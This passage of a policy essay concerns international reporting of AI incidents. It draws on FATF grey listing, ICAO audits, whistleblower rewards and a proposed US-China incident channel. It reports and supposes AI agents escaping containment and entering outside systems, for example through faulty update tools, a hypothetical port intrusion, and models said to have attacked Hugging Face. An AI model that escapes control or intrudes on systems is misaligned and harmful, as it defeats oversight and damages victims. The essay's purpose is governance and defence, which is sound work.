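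The body could make it harder to guess which developer was involved by waiting until it had several similar incidents and then describing the weakness they shared instead of any one event. For example, it could report that agents have escaped through software that fetches updates from the internet, so that every developer would know what to check. If other developers had the same weakness and their agents might exploit it that week, the body would have to warn them privately at once and publish later. It should also never withhold a warning from a victim, whatever it has promised the developer.

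The middle course also reduces accountability somewhat, since insurers and voters could not see which developers kept failing. The body could publish how often each developer or state reported late, which would reward candour. Publishing the number of reports from each developer would instead make the most candid company look the worst.

The best compromise seems to be to treat incidents that caused harm differently from near misses. When an incident has injured people or shut down a service, the victims already know about it, so secrecy protects little and the body can publish its finding after engineers have fixed the weakness. For near misses, the body would publish only the lessons. The signatories would get less than they asked for, since some containment failures would never be published under a developer's name.

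This compromise doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA. The aviation and nuclear systems collect reports of engineering failures, which other engineers can repair once they know about them.

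### More than one route to the body

If a government won't pass on what it knows, confidentiality rules may make no difference. An agreement could instead let developers send the same notification to the body and their government at the same time. This would also have reduced the damage from the neglected mailbox in Australia, because the body could have phoned an official who was expecting such calls.

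After Chernobyl, companies that run commercial nuclear plants created their own channel for sharing accounts of incidents, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989. They also use it to inspect one another's plants, and both the accounts and the inspections are confidential. The association shows that companies will exchange embarrassing information across borders, at least when an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, which the association's members rarely do.

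With several reporting routes, one source can also correct or add to another. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added information to another 7 percent that had come from other sources. The FAA's systems captured an estimated 91 percent of collisions with commercial aircraft, according to a study cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper. AI reporting is unlikely to reach that rate, because escaped AI agents are harder to find than dead birds on runways.

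Extra reporting routes can also burden companies. American companies already face at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies, and some of these overlap. A single form that goes to every recipient would avoid some of this burden. Governments may still object to direct reports for security reasons, and could order a developer to remove details or send nothing. The White House's request to withhold models from Britain's AI institute suggests that American officials would at least want to see a notification first.

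Whistleblower channels work even if the company and its government both stay silent. The best evidence for them comes from corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare, where the law lets them share in the money the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. The gap is large, though the industries also differ in other ways.

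Members would need a fund to pay rewards, because an AI incident often involves no stolen money to pay them from. They would also have to protect employees from lawsuits and prosecution, because the body cannot prevent either.

Some governments have nothing to report because they cannot recognise an incident, and technical help can address this. The subsidised meningitis vaccines are the best evidence that help can bring in reports. For AI, the body could pay for a duty desk, train officials to preserve server records and lend investigators to a victim. It should offer basic help before any incident, so that states can get it without admitting a failure. A state might fear that visiting investigators would learn about its other weaknesses, so it should be able to choose the investigators from a list.

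Rich countries have capacity problems too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China about the risks. Responsibility in China is similarly divided. A foreign official with an urgent alert might not know which office to call.

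### The proposed US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September to set up an incident channel, but left most of these choices open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a standing arrangement that would answer such questions, the U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

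- agreeing definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting and reviewing what happened after an incident

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering military and civilian matters. The two sides would adapt their existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world, such as drones. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

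They recommend introducing the dialogue in phases. Agreeing on definitions would naturally come before notifications, and notifications before joint reviews of incidents, because each step depends on the one before. Routine exchanges can start at once and would let the people on each side get to know one another. For the definitions, Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests the three categories of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Officials could notify each other of the first two, but not of systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, because these don't happen on a particular date.

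*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier paper by Elmgren and Koh from the same think tank, has more detail on notification procedures. They suggest a voluntary channel for technical facts only, with no discussion of blame. Civilian agencies would run it because military channels are more likely to close in a crisis. The State Department could run the American end with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models from the leading developers. China's Foreign Ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration. The existing telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be too slow for responding to an agent that can cross several networks in an hour.

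Elmgren and Koh's definition would nevertheless exclude most of the early warnings. It covers only incidents that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response", so the Medicare breach would not qualify. Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to exclude hostile acts by states. That is sensible once everyone knows who was responsible, but in the first hours a victim may not know whether it faces an accident or an attack. The rule should let either side ask about an event without classifying it first.

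In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and excluding export controls. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. The limited agenda would make the talks easier to sustain but, as at Geneva in 2024, might offer China little in return for candour.

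### A reporting path for one intrusion

This example and the agreement it assumes are hypothetical. The agreement lists an AI agent's unauthorised entry into an outside system as a notifiable event. The developer must alert its government and the body within 24 hours of the first reasonable suspicion, using one form for both. In the example, an agent from a developer in country A breaks into the booking system of a port in country B.

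| Hour | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent | It leaves a test through a faulty update tool and enters the port's server. Nobody notices. |
| 3 | The developer | A monitor flags an unknown connection. An engineer cuts the agent off and preserves its logs. The 24-hour deadline starts. |
| 5 | The developer | It sends a one-page alert to country A and the body, marked "unconfirmed". The page gives the port's server address but not the model's name. |
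| 6 | The body | The duty officer telephones country B's contact point and confirms that somebody there has read the alert. |
| 7 | Country B | Officials call the port, which isolates the server and copies its records. |
| 9 | Country A | Its contact tells country B that a private company was running the agent and that no government agency had directed it. |
| 14 | The port | Its staff find a new user account and a second unfamiliar address, which belongs to a hospital in country C. They send both to the body. |
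| 15 | The body | It warns country C. It also asks the developer whether the agent contacted the hospital. |
| 24 | The developer | It confirms the contact, identifies the faulty tool and sends a first update. |
| 26 | The body | It privately warns other developers that use the same tool, without naming the one that reported. |
| 72 | The developer | It sends a preliminary report with a timeline and digital fingerprints of the logs. |

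The developer has met its deadline with 22 hours to spare, so it keeps its protection from fines for late reporting, but the port can still claim compensation. The full report follows within 30 days. The body later publishes a finding if the port had to stop loading ships; otherwise it publishes only a lesson about update tools.

Country B cannot yet check what country A told it at hour 9. It has the port's records, and can compare them with the developer's logs if the developer shares them. The early call still matters, because an intrusion that B discovered on its own would look much more like spying than one A had reported first.

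The path takes longer if the developer's monitor misses the connection. Suppose the port's staff notice the strange account at hour 30. Country B then notifies the body without knowing who was responsible or whether AI was involved. The body circulates the address the intruder came from, and the developer finds it in its own records at hour 50. Something similar happened when Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July and OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models had carried it out, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. A form that required the victim to name the developer would have been useless until then.

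In the worst case, country A orders the developer to say nothing, and the body's request for the logs goes unanswered. The body then has the port's records and an address that leads to a rented server. It can still warn country C about the hospital, but it will not learn about the update tool unless an employee reports it or another developer's agent escapes in the same way.

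## Which rules make action on findings more likely

A finding can have consequences even if the body's members never vote for sanctions. Suppose the body rated how well each country controls its AI developers. Hospitals and banks could use the ratings to decide which models to buy, and regulators could use them to decide which models to allow on the market. Each would be acting to protect itself, so nobody would have to bear the burden of a penalty that mainly helped others. Banks already use country ratings of this kind from an organisation that has no power over banks.

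### How a country gets onto the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards for fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It is not based on a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not binding. In 2022 it had a staff of 65, and nine regional bodies had extended its standards to more than 200 economies, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022).

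FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes how a country gets onto its public list and off it again:

1. Experts evaluate the country's laws and how well they work in practice.
2. A poor result starts a review. One test is whether the country falls short on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations. A country that delays publication of its results also goes under review.
3. The country has a year to correct the problems, with help from FATF or its regional body.
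4. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with it. The government makes a high-level political commitment to the plan, and FATF adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list.
5. FATF publishes an update three times a year, with the problems that remain.
6. When the country has completed nearly all of the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms are under way and likely to last. FATF then decides whether to remove it.

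Members take these decisions by consensus, according to the Ugandan Financial Intelligence Authority's *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025).

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024, decided on 19 June 2026 that the country had substantially completed its plan, and removed it on 30 October 2026 after a visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

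FATF also keeps a "black list" for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. It asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to require closer checks on business with Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar if the country has not made further progress by February 2027.

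By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions and removed 85 of them, about three-quarters, after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence service, SAMIFIN. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026. FATF removed four in October and added none, which leaves 18.

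### How banks respond

The grey list does not restrict any transaction. FATF says in *Increased monitoring october 2023* (2023) that it does not call for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers.

National regulators nevertheless draw banks' attention to the list. In June 2026, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encouraged the firms it licenses to consider the listed countries' risks (*Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions*, 2026). The European Union and Britain also use FATF's lists, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). A bank that handles a payment from a listed country therefore has more to check, and more to explain to its supervisor if the money turns out to be criminal. It may charge more or decline the business.

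In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, the political scientist Julia Morse (2019) calls this "market enforcement". She found that international banks moved resources away from listed states, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. Her later book, which Zerden reviews, describes how banks in Thailand and the Philippines supported new legislation because they felt the costs first. A listed government cannot lobby FATF to stop the banks from moving resources away, because the banks make their own decisions.

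Morse expects markets to enforce an organisation's ratings only where the organisation is a credible judge and the rated countries compete for capital. An AI body would have to meet similar conditions, and a country that could do without foreign customers, investors and chips would have little to fear from a bad rating.

Other researchers doubt that listing does much financial harm. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) re-examined Morse's evidence on banks. Morse had estimated the fall in cross-border bank liabilities at about 14 percent, but missing data had left only ten countries in her model. In the version published in 2024, Case-Ruchala and Nance used all 47 countries listed in the period, plus 88 that FATF had never listed. They estimated a fall of between 2 and 3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They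 also found no clear harm to foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

They point out that banks receive many conflicting lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so banks may not need FATF's list. In their view, governments pass laws because they believe, largely wrongly, that being listed will hurt them. If so, an AI body's rating might influence governments even if markets ignored it, but perhaps only until governments noticed that markets were ignoring it.

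The most recent estimate supports Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) looked for sudden changes around the dates when FATF published its decisions. They estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for a country that produces $25 billion a quarter. They also cite a 2016 study of bank payment messages by Collin and colleagues, in which listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

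These results can be partly reconciled. A temporary fall in new money could be too small to show in Case-Ruchala and Nance's main test, which uses the total that banks owe across borders. Lagarda and Verastegui also find that the losses fall mostly on emerging and developing economies. Listing therefore probably costs some countries money, but less than their governments fear.

After FATF removes a country from its list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow returns, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. This weakens the incentive to comply, because a country that has already lost its foreign partners gains less by correcting the fault than it would have gained by staying off the list. An AI body could face the same problem if hospitals abroad had already replaced a country's models with a competitor's.

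### Changing the law without changing conduct

FATF has been much better at changing laws than at changing what banks do. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 percent of states largely or fully comply with the recommendation to criminalize money laundering. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the outcomes its evaluators had assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness.

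It is unknown whether FATF listing reduces crime. Zerden notes that Morse did not test this, and neither did Lagarda and Verastegui. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports a preliminary finding that terrorism was still rising three years after countries were listed. But FATF may be more likely to list countries where terrorism is already getting worse.

A government could do well on an AI rating in the same superficial way, by passing a reporting law and naming an office that has no staff. The body should therefore test whether the system works in practice. It could send each national office a mock alert at night and time the reply, which would have exposed Australia's neglected mailbox.

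Ratings also lose credibility if powerful states escape them. FATF has some independence, since its grey list has included at least 18 official US allies by Morse's count. But it suspended Russia's membership in 2023 and had still not listed the country by February 2026, according to Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку*. Jeremy Lin, writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that members have manoeuvred to influence FATF's decisions and that it needs independent oversight.

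Poor countries made up much of the list, so FATF (2024) changed its criteria to prioritise its own members, rich countries, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It will review the least developed countries only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it expects to list about half as many countries with weak administrations as before. An AI body could similarly concentrate on the few countries that host frontier developers or very large data centres.

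### Aviation audits

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how states supervise their airlines. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a sound way of licensing airlines. At first, states kept most of the results confidential. In 2006 their aviation authorities agreed to publish summaries, and to name any state that had not consented to publication by March 2008.

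ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other states can bar it from their airspace. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states must recognise one another's safety certificates only if the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a state falls below those standards, others can restrict its airlines without necessarily breaking the treaty.

The United States itself assesses other countries against ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on that country's airlines under a shared flight code. The EU bans some airlines altogether.

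States can respond differently to the same audit, as they did with Thailand. In early 2015 ICAO found serious faults in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December, but the EU imposed no ban. ICAO withdrew its warning about these faults in 2017, after Thailand had re-examined its airlines, but the United States did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

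Aviation restrictions avoid much of the collective-action problem because each state imposes them to protect its own passengers. They can also be mild enough to use against allies. The United States downgraded Israel's aviation safety rating from 2008 to 2012, for example, without stopping its existing flights. The audits' effect on safety is harder to judge because aircraft and training improved over the same years.

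Aviation has an advantage over AI because a foreign airline needs permission to land. A developer may need similar permission to sell its model in another country, but an escaped agent can act there without it, as the Medicare breach showed.

### Certifying jurisdictions rather than companies

Robert Trager and colleagues applied these models to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (states and their systems of AI regulation) rather than individual companies. National regulators would license and inspect developers, and the organisation would check that the regulators met international standards.

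Member states would then use their own laws to ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues left military AI out of the proposal.

The organisation would need far fewer auditors if it certified jurisdictions rather than companies. If 20 countries had ten developers each, it would audit 20 regulators instead of 200 companies. The companies' secrets would mostly stay in their own countries, which should make the arrangement easier for governments to accept. A country's careful developers would also have a reason to complain about a careless one, because all of them could lose access to foreign markets if the country lost its certificate.

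The same feature makes a certificate hard to withdraw. A coalition that decertified the United States because of one company would lose access to the products of every American developer, so members would probably tolerate serious faults before doing so. Several grades of certification would help, like the American aviation rating that blocks new routes but allows existing ones to continue.

Customs officers would also struggle to apply an import ban, because they can't tell by looking at a car part whether its designer used an uncertified model. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips, exporters could sell to compliant users in countries that now face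 a general ban. Access to chips would then reward good standing, and losing that access would be a penalty.

A milder incentive would be for members to accept one another's safety tests. A developer in a certified country could then test its model once and sell it in every member country, while a developer in an uncertified country would have to repeat the tests in each one. Members would lose little by applying this rule, because they would still get the model after the repeat tests.

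### From clarification to suspension

Withdrawing all these benefits at once would make little sense if a state had only filed a report late. An agreement could instead set out a sequence of responses like the hypothetical one below, which borrows from FATF and the treaties described earlier.

| Step | When it applies | What happens | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Evidence contradicts a report, or a report is missing | The state has 14 days to explain in confidence | The body's staff |
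| Action plan | The explanation reveals a fault | The state agrees deadlines and can ask for help | The state and the body |
| Lower rating | The state misses a deadline | The body publishes the rating and the reason | Buyers, insurers and regulators |
| Loss of benefits | The plan is still incomplete six months later | The state loses its vote and access to shared evaluations | The body |
| Restricted access | The state refuses to cooperate for a further six months | Members stop accepting its tests and limit chip exports | Member states |

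In a gradual approach, the early steps help governments that lack staff or misunderstood the rule, and the later ones put pressure on those that could comply but choose not to. This also gives the body evidence about which kind of government it is dealing with, since one that accepts help and still does nothing can no longer credibly say it was unable to comply.

The convention on trade in endangered species, CITES, shows how quickly the last step can work. On 27 March 2023 it recommended that members suspend trade with Mexico in all CITES-listed species, because Mexico's plan to protect the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise, was inadequate. Mexico produced a better plan, and CITES withdrew the recommendation on 13 April, before anyone could know whether the new plan would save the vaquita.

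Such a sequence could take more than a year, which is too slow for an emergency. The body would have to warn potential victims immediately, whatever step the state had reached.

States could also stall by refusing to supply evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume a refusing state has something to hide. The body could then act without first proving what was in the missing logs.

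Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties when evidence remains ambiguous. Suppose the full penalty for secretly training a model is a loss of 10, and the body thinks it 60 percent likely that a state has done so. If members act only on findings that are 90 percent certain, a state that hides enough of the evidence to stay below that threshold loses nothing. If they scale the penalty to the probability, the state loses 6.

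An innocent state with the same suspicious power readings would also lose 6. Partial penalties, such as a delay in chip deliveries, should therefore be easy to reverse and should stop when the state clears up the doubt. Baker and colleagues also warn against letting one party control a device that can both monitor chips and disable them. They would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

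### Consequences that follow unless members stop them

A sequence of penalties can stall at any step that needs a vote. Suppose a body has 30 members and needs a two-thirds majority, or 20 votes, to act. Twelve members want to suspend a state's benefits, eight are against it, and ten don't want to offend anyone. The suspension fails by eight votes. If the suspension instead took effect unless 20 members voted to stop it, it would go ahead, because only eight members oppose it.

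The World Trade Organization adopted an extreme version of this rule in 1995. Before that, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Since then, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can retaliate with tariffs unless every member objects.

But the United States blocked the system another way, by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses can still appeal, which leaves the ruling unresolved because there are no judges to hear the appeal. An AI agreement would need a rule for filling such posts when members disagree.

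Another weakness is that political pressure can shift from governments to the officials who start the penalty process, as it did under the European Union's budget rules. Since 2011, a fine that the European Commission recommends against a eurozone country takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes it down. When Spain and Portugal missed their budget targets in 2016, the Commission itself recommended fines of zero.

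An AI body could reduce that pressure by tying the first consequences to facts that need no judgement. For example, a state's rating could fall once its declaration is more than 60 days late, without anyone recommending it. This would not work for the harder question of whether a developer's account of an incident was complete.

### When a penalty discourages reporting

Penalties that encourage states to correct faults may also encourage them to hide incidents. In the earlier model, a government reports an incident when the probability of discovery is greater than (C − B) / P, where B is what it gains by reporting, C is what it loses by reporting, and P is what it loses if others discover that it concealed the incident.

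The table starts from the earlier figures and adds a penalty of 4 in three different ways.

| What the penalty applies to | C | B | P | Reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Every reported incident | 14 | 2 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Every incident, whether reported or discovered | 14 | 2 | 24 | 0.50 |
| Concealment alone | 10 | 2 | 24 | 0.33 |

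A government that puts the chance of discovery at 45 percent would report an incident if the body did not penalise incidents. It would conceal the incident if the body penalised either reported incidents only or all incidents equally. The members would have to raise P by 10 to cancel the effect of a penalty of 4 on reported incidents, because (14 − 2) / 30 is again 0.4.

A rule that penalises concealment and leaves honest reports alone is hard to enforce, because the body has to show that the government knew about the incident. Nobody has suggested, for example, that the US government knew about the Medicare breach before Australia did. It would be easier to penalise a state for having no law that makes its developers report, since anyone can check whether the law exists.

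Markets make the problem harder because the body does not control them. If buyers avoided every country that reported an escaped agent, this would raise C just as a fine would. The rating should therefore measure how well a government supervises its developers and exclude the number of incidents. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, got off the grey list partly by investigating and prosecuting more money laundering, so the crimes it uncovered counted in its favour.

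A penalty for refusing to correct a fault is fairer, and it leaves the threshold unchanged for a government that expects to correct the fault. But a government that knows it will refuse, perhaps because correction would mean withdrawing its best model, would add the penalty to C. The most serious incidents are the most likely to require such a correction. No choice of penalty fully removes this conflict, so the body would still need evidence from outside the government.

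### Would strict terms keep the United States and China out?

A strict agreement can prevent fewer incidents than a mild one if countries whose developers account for many of the incidents stay out. For example, if the members' developers account for a fifth of the world's serious incidents, a strict agreement that prevents half of those incidents reduces the world total by 10 percent. If the members' developers account for nine-tenths, a mild agreement that prevents a quarter of their incidents reduces the total by 22.5 percent.

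The United States and China both have reasons to avoid strict terms. According to Baker and colleagues, their lawmakers have backed away from more ambitious rules on large AI systems because each government fears falling behind the other. The US administration has since rejected global governance of AI outright. A treaty that let other countries cut off American companies would be even harder for it to accept.

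States can also leave an agreement when its terms become burdensome. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and in December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said meeting the target would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The penalty gave Canada no reason to stay, though it probably was not the main reason for leaving.

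However, the United States and China both belong to FATF and ICAO and let foreign experts examine how they regulate banks and airlines. FATF's members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026. But neither country has ever been on FATF's grey list, so neither has had to accept the full consequences. They also don't see banking supervision or airline inspection as a race for military advantage.

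An agreement could start with declarations, clarification and published ratings, and add restricted access later. Members would then see how the body used its first powers before giving it more. The second stage might never come, because the countries with the most to lose from it would have a say in whether it did. A timetable in the original agreement would help, particularly if the later steps took effect unless a large majority postponed them.

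### A coalition without them

If the United States and China stay out, other countries could make access to their markets conditional on good standing. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which required members to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals, and some products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions were essential to the treaty's success, because each country that joined gave the remaining ones a stronger reason to follow. But the United States was an early supporter, so the coalition included the largest market from the start.

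The EU had less success when it acted without the United States and China. In 2012 it began to require airlines from every country to hold emission permits for flights to and from European airports. China told its airlines not to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from complying. In November the EU suspended the requirement for flights to and from other continents.

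The EU also tried to publish its own money-laundering list in 2019. The Commission proposed 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories, but the EU's member governments rejected the list within a month. According to Zerden, Morse treats this failure as evidence of FATF's unusual authority.

A coalition on AI would have one strong asset in ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. The Netherlands signed the Call for Control in September. But the machines contain American technology, which gives the US government influence over where ASML can sell them. The Dutch government would also be risking its most valuable company on behalf of every other member.

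A small demand would be more likely to succeed than a large one. The coalition could require any developer that sells a model in its markets to promptly notify the body of serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already signed a declaration in favour of sharing such information, and notifying the body would cost them far less than leaving the European market. The body would then receive reports from American companies even though their government was not a member. That government could still forbid them to report, as China forbade its airlines to comply with the EU's aviation emissions rules in 2012.
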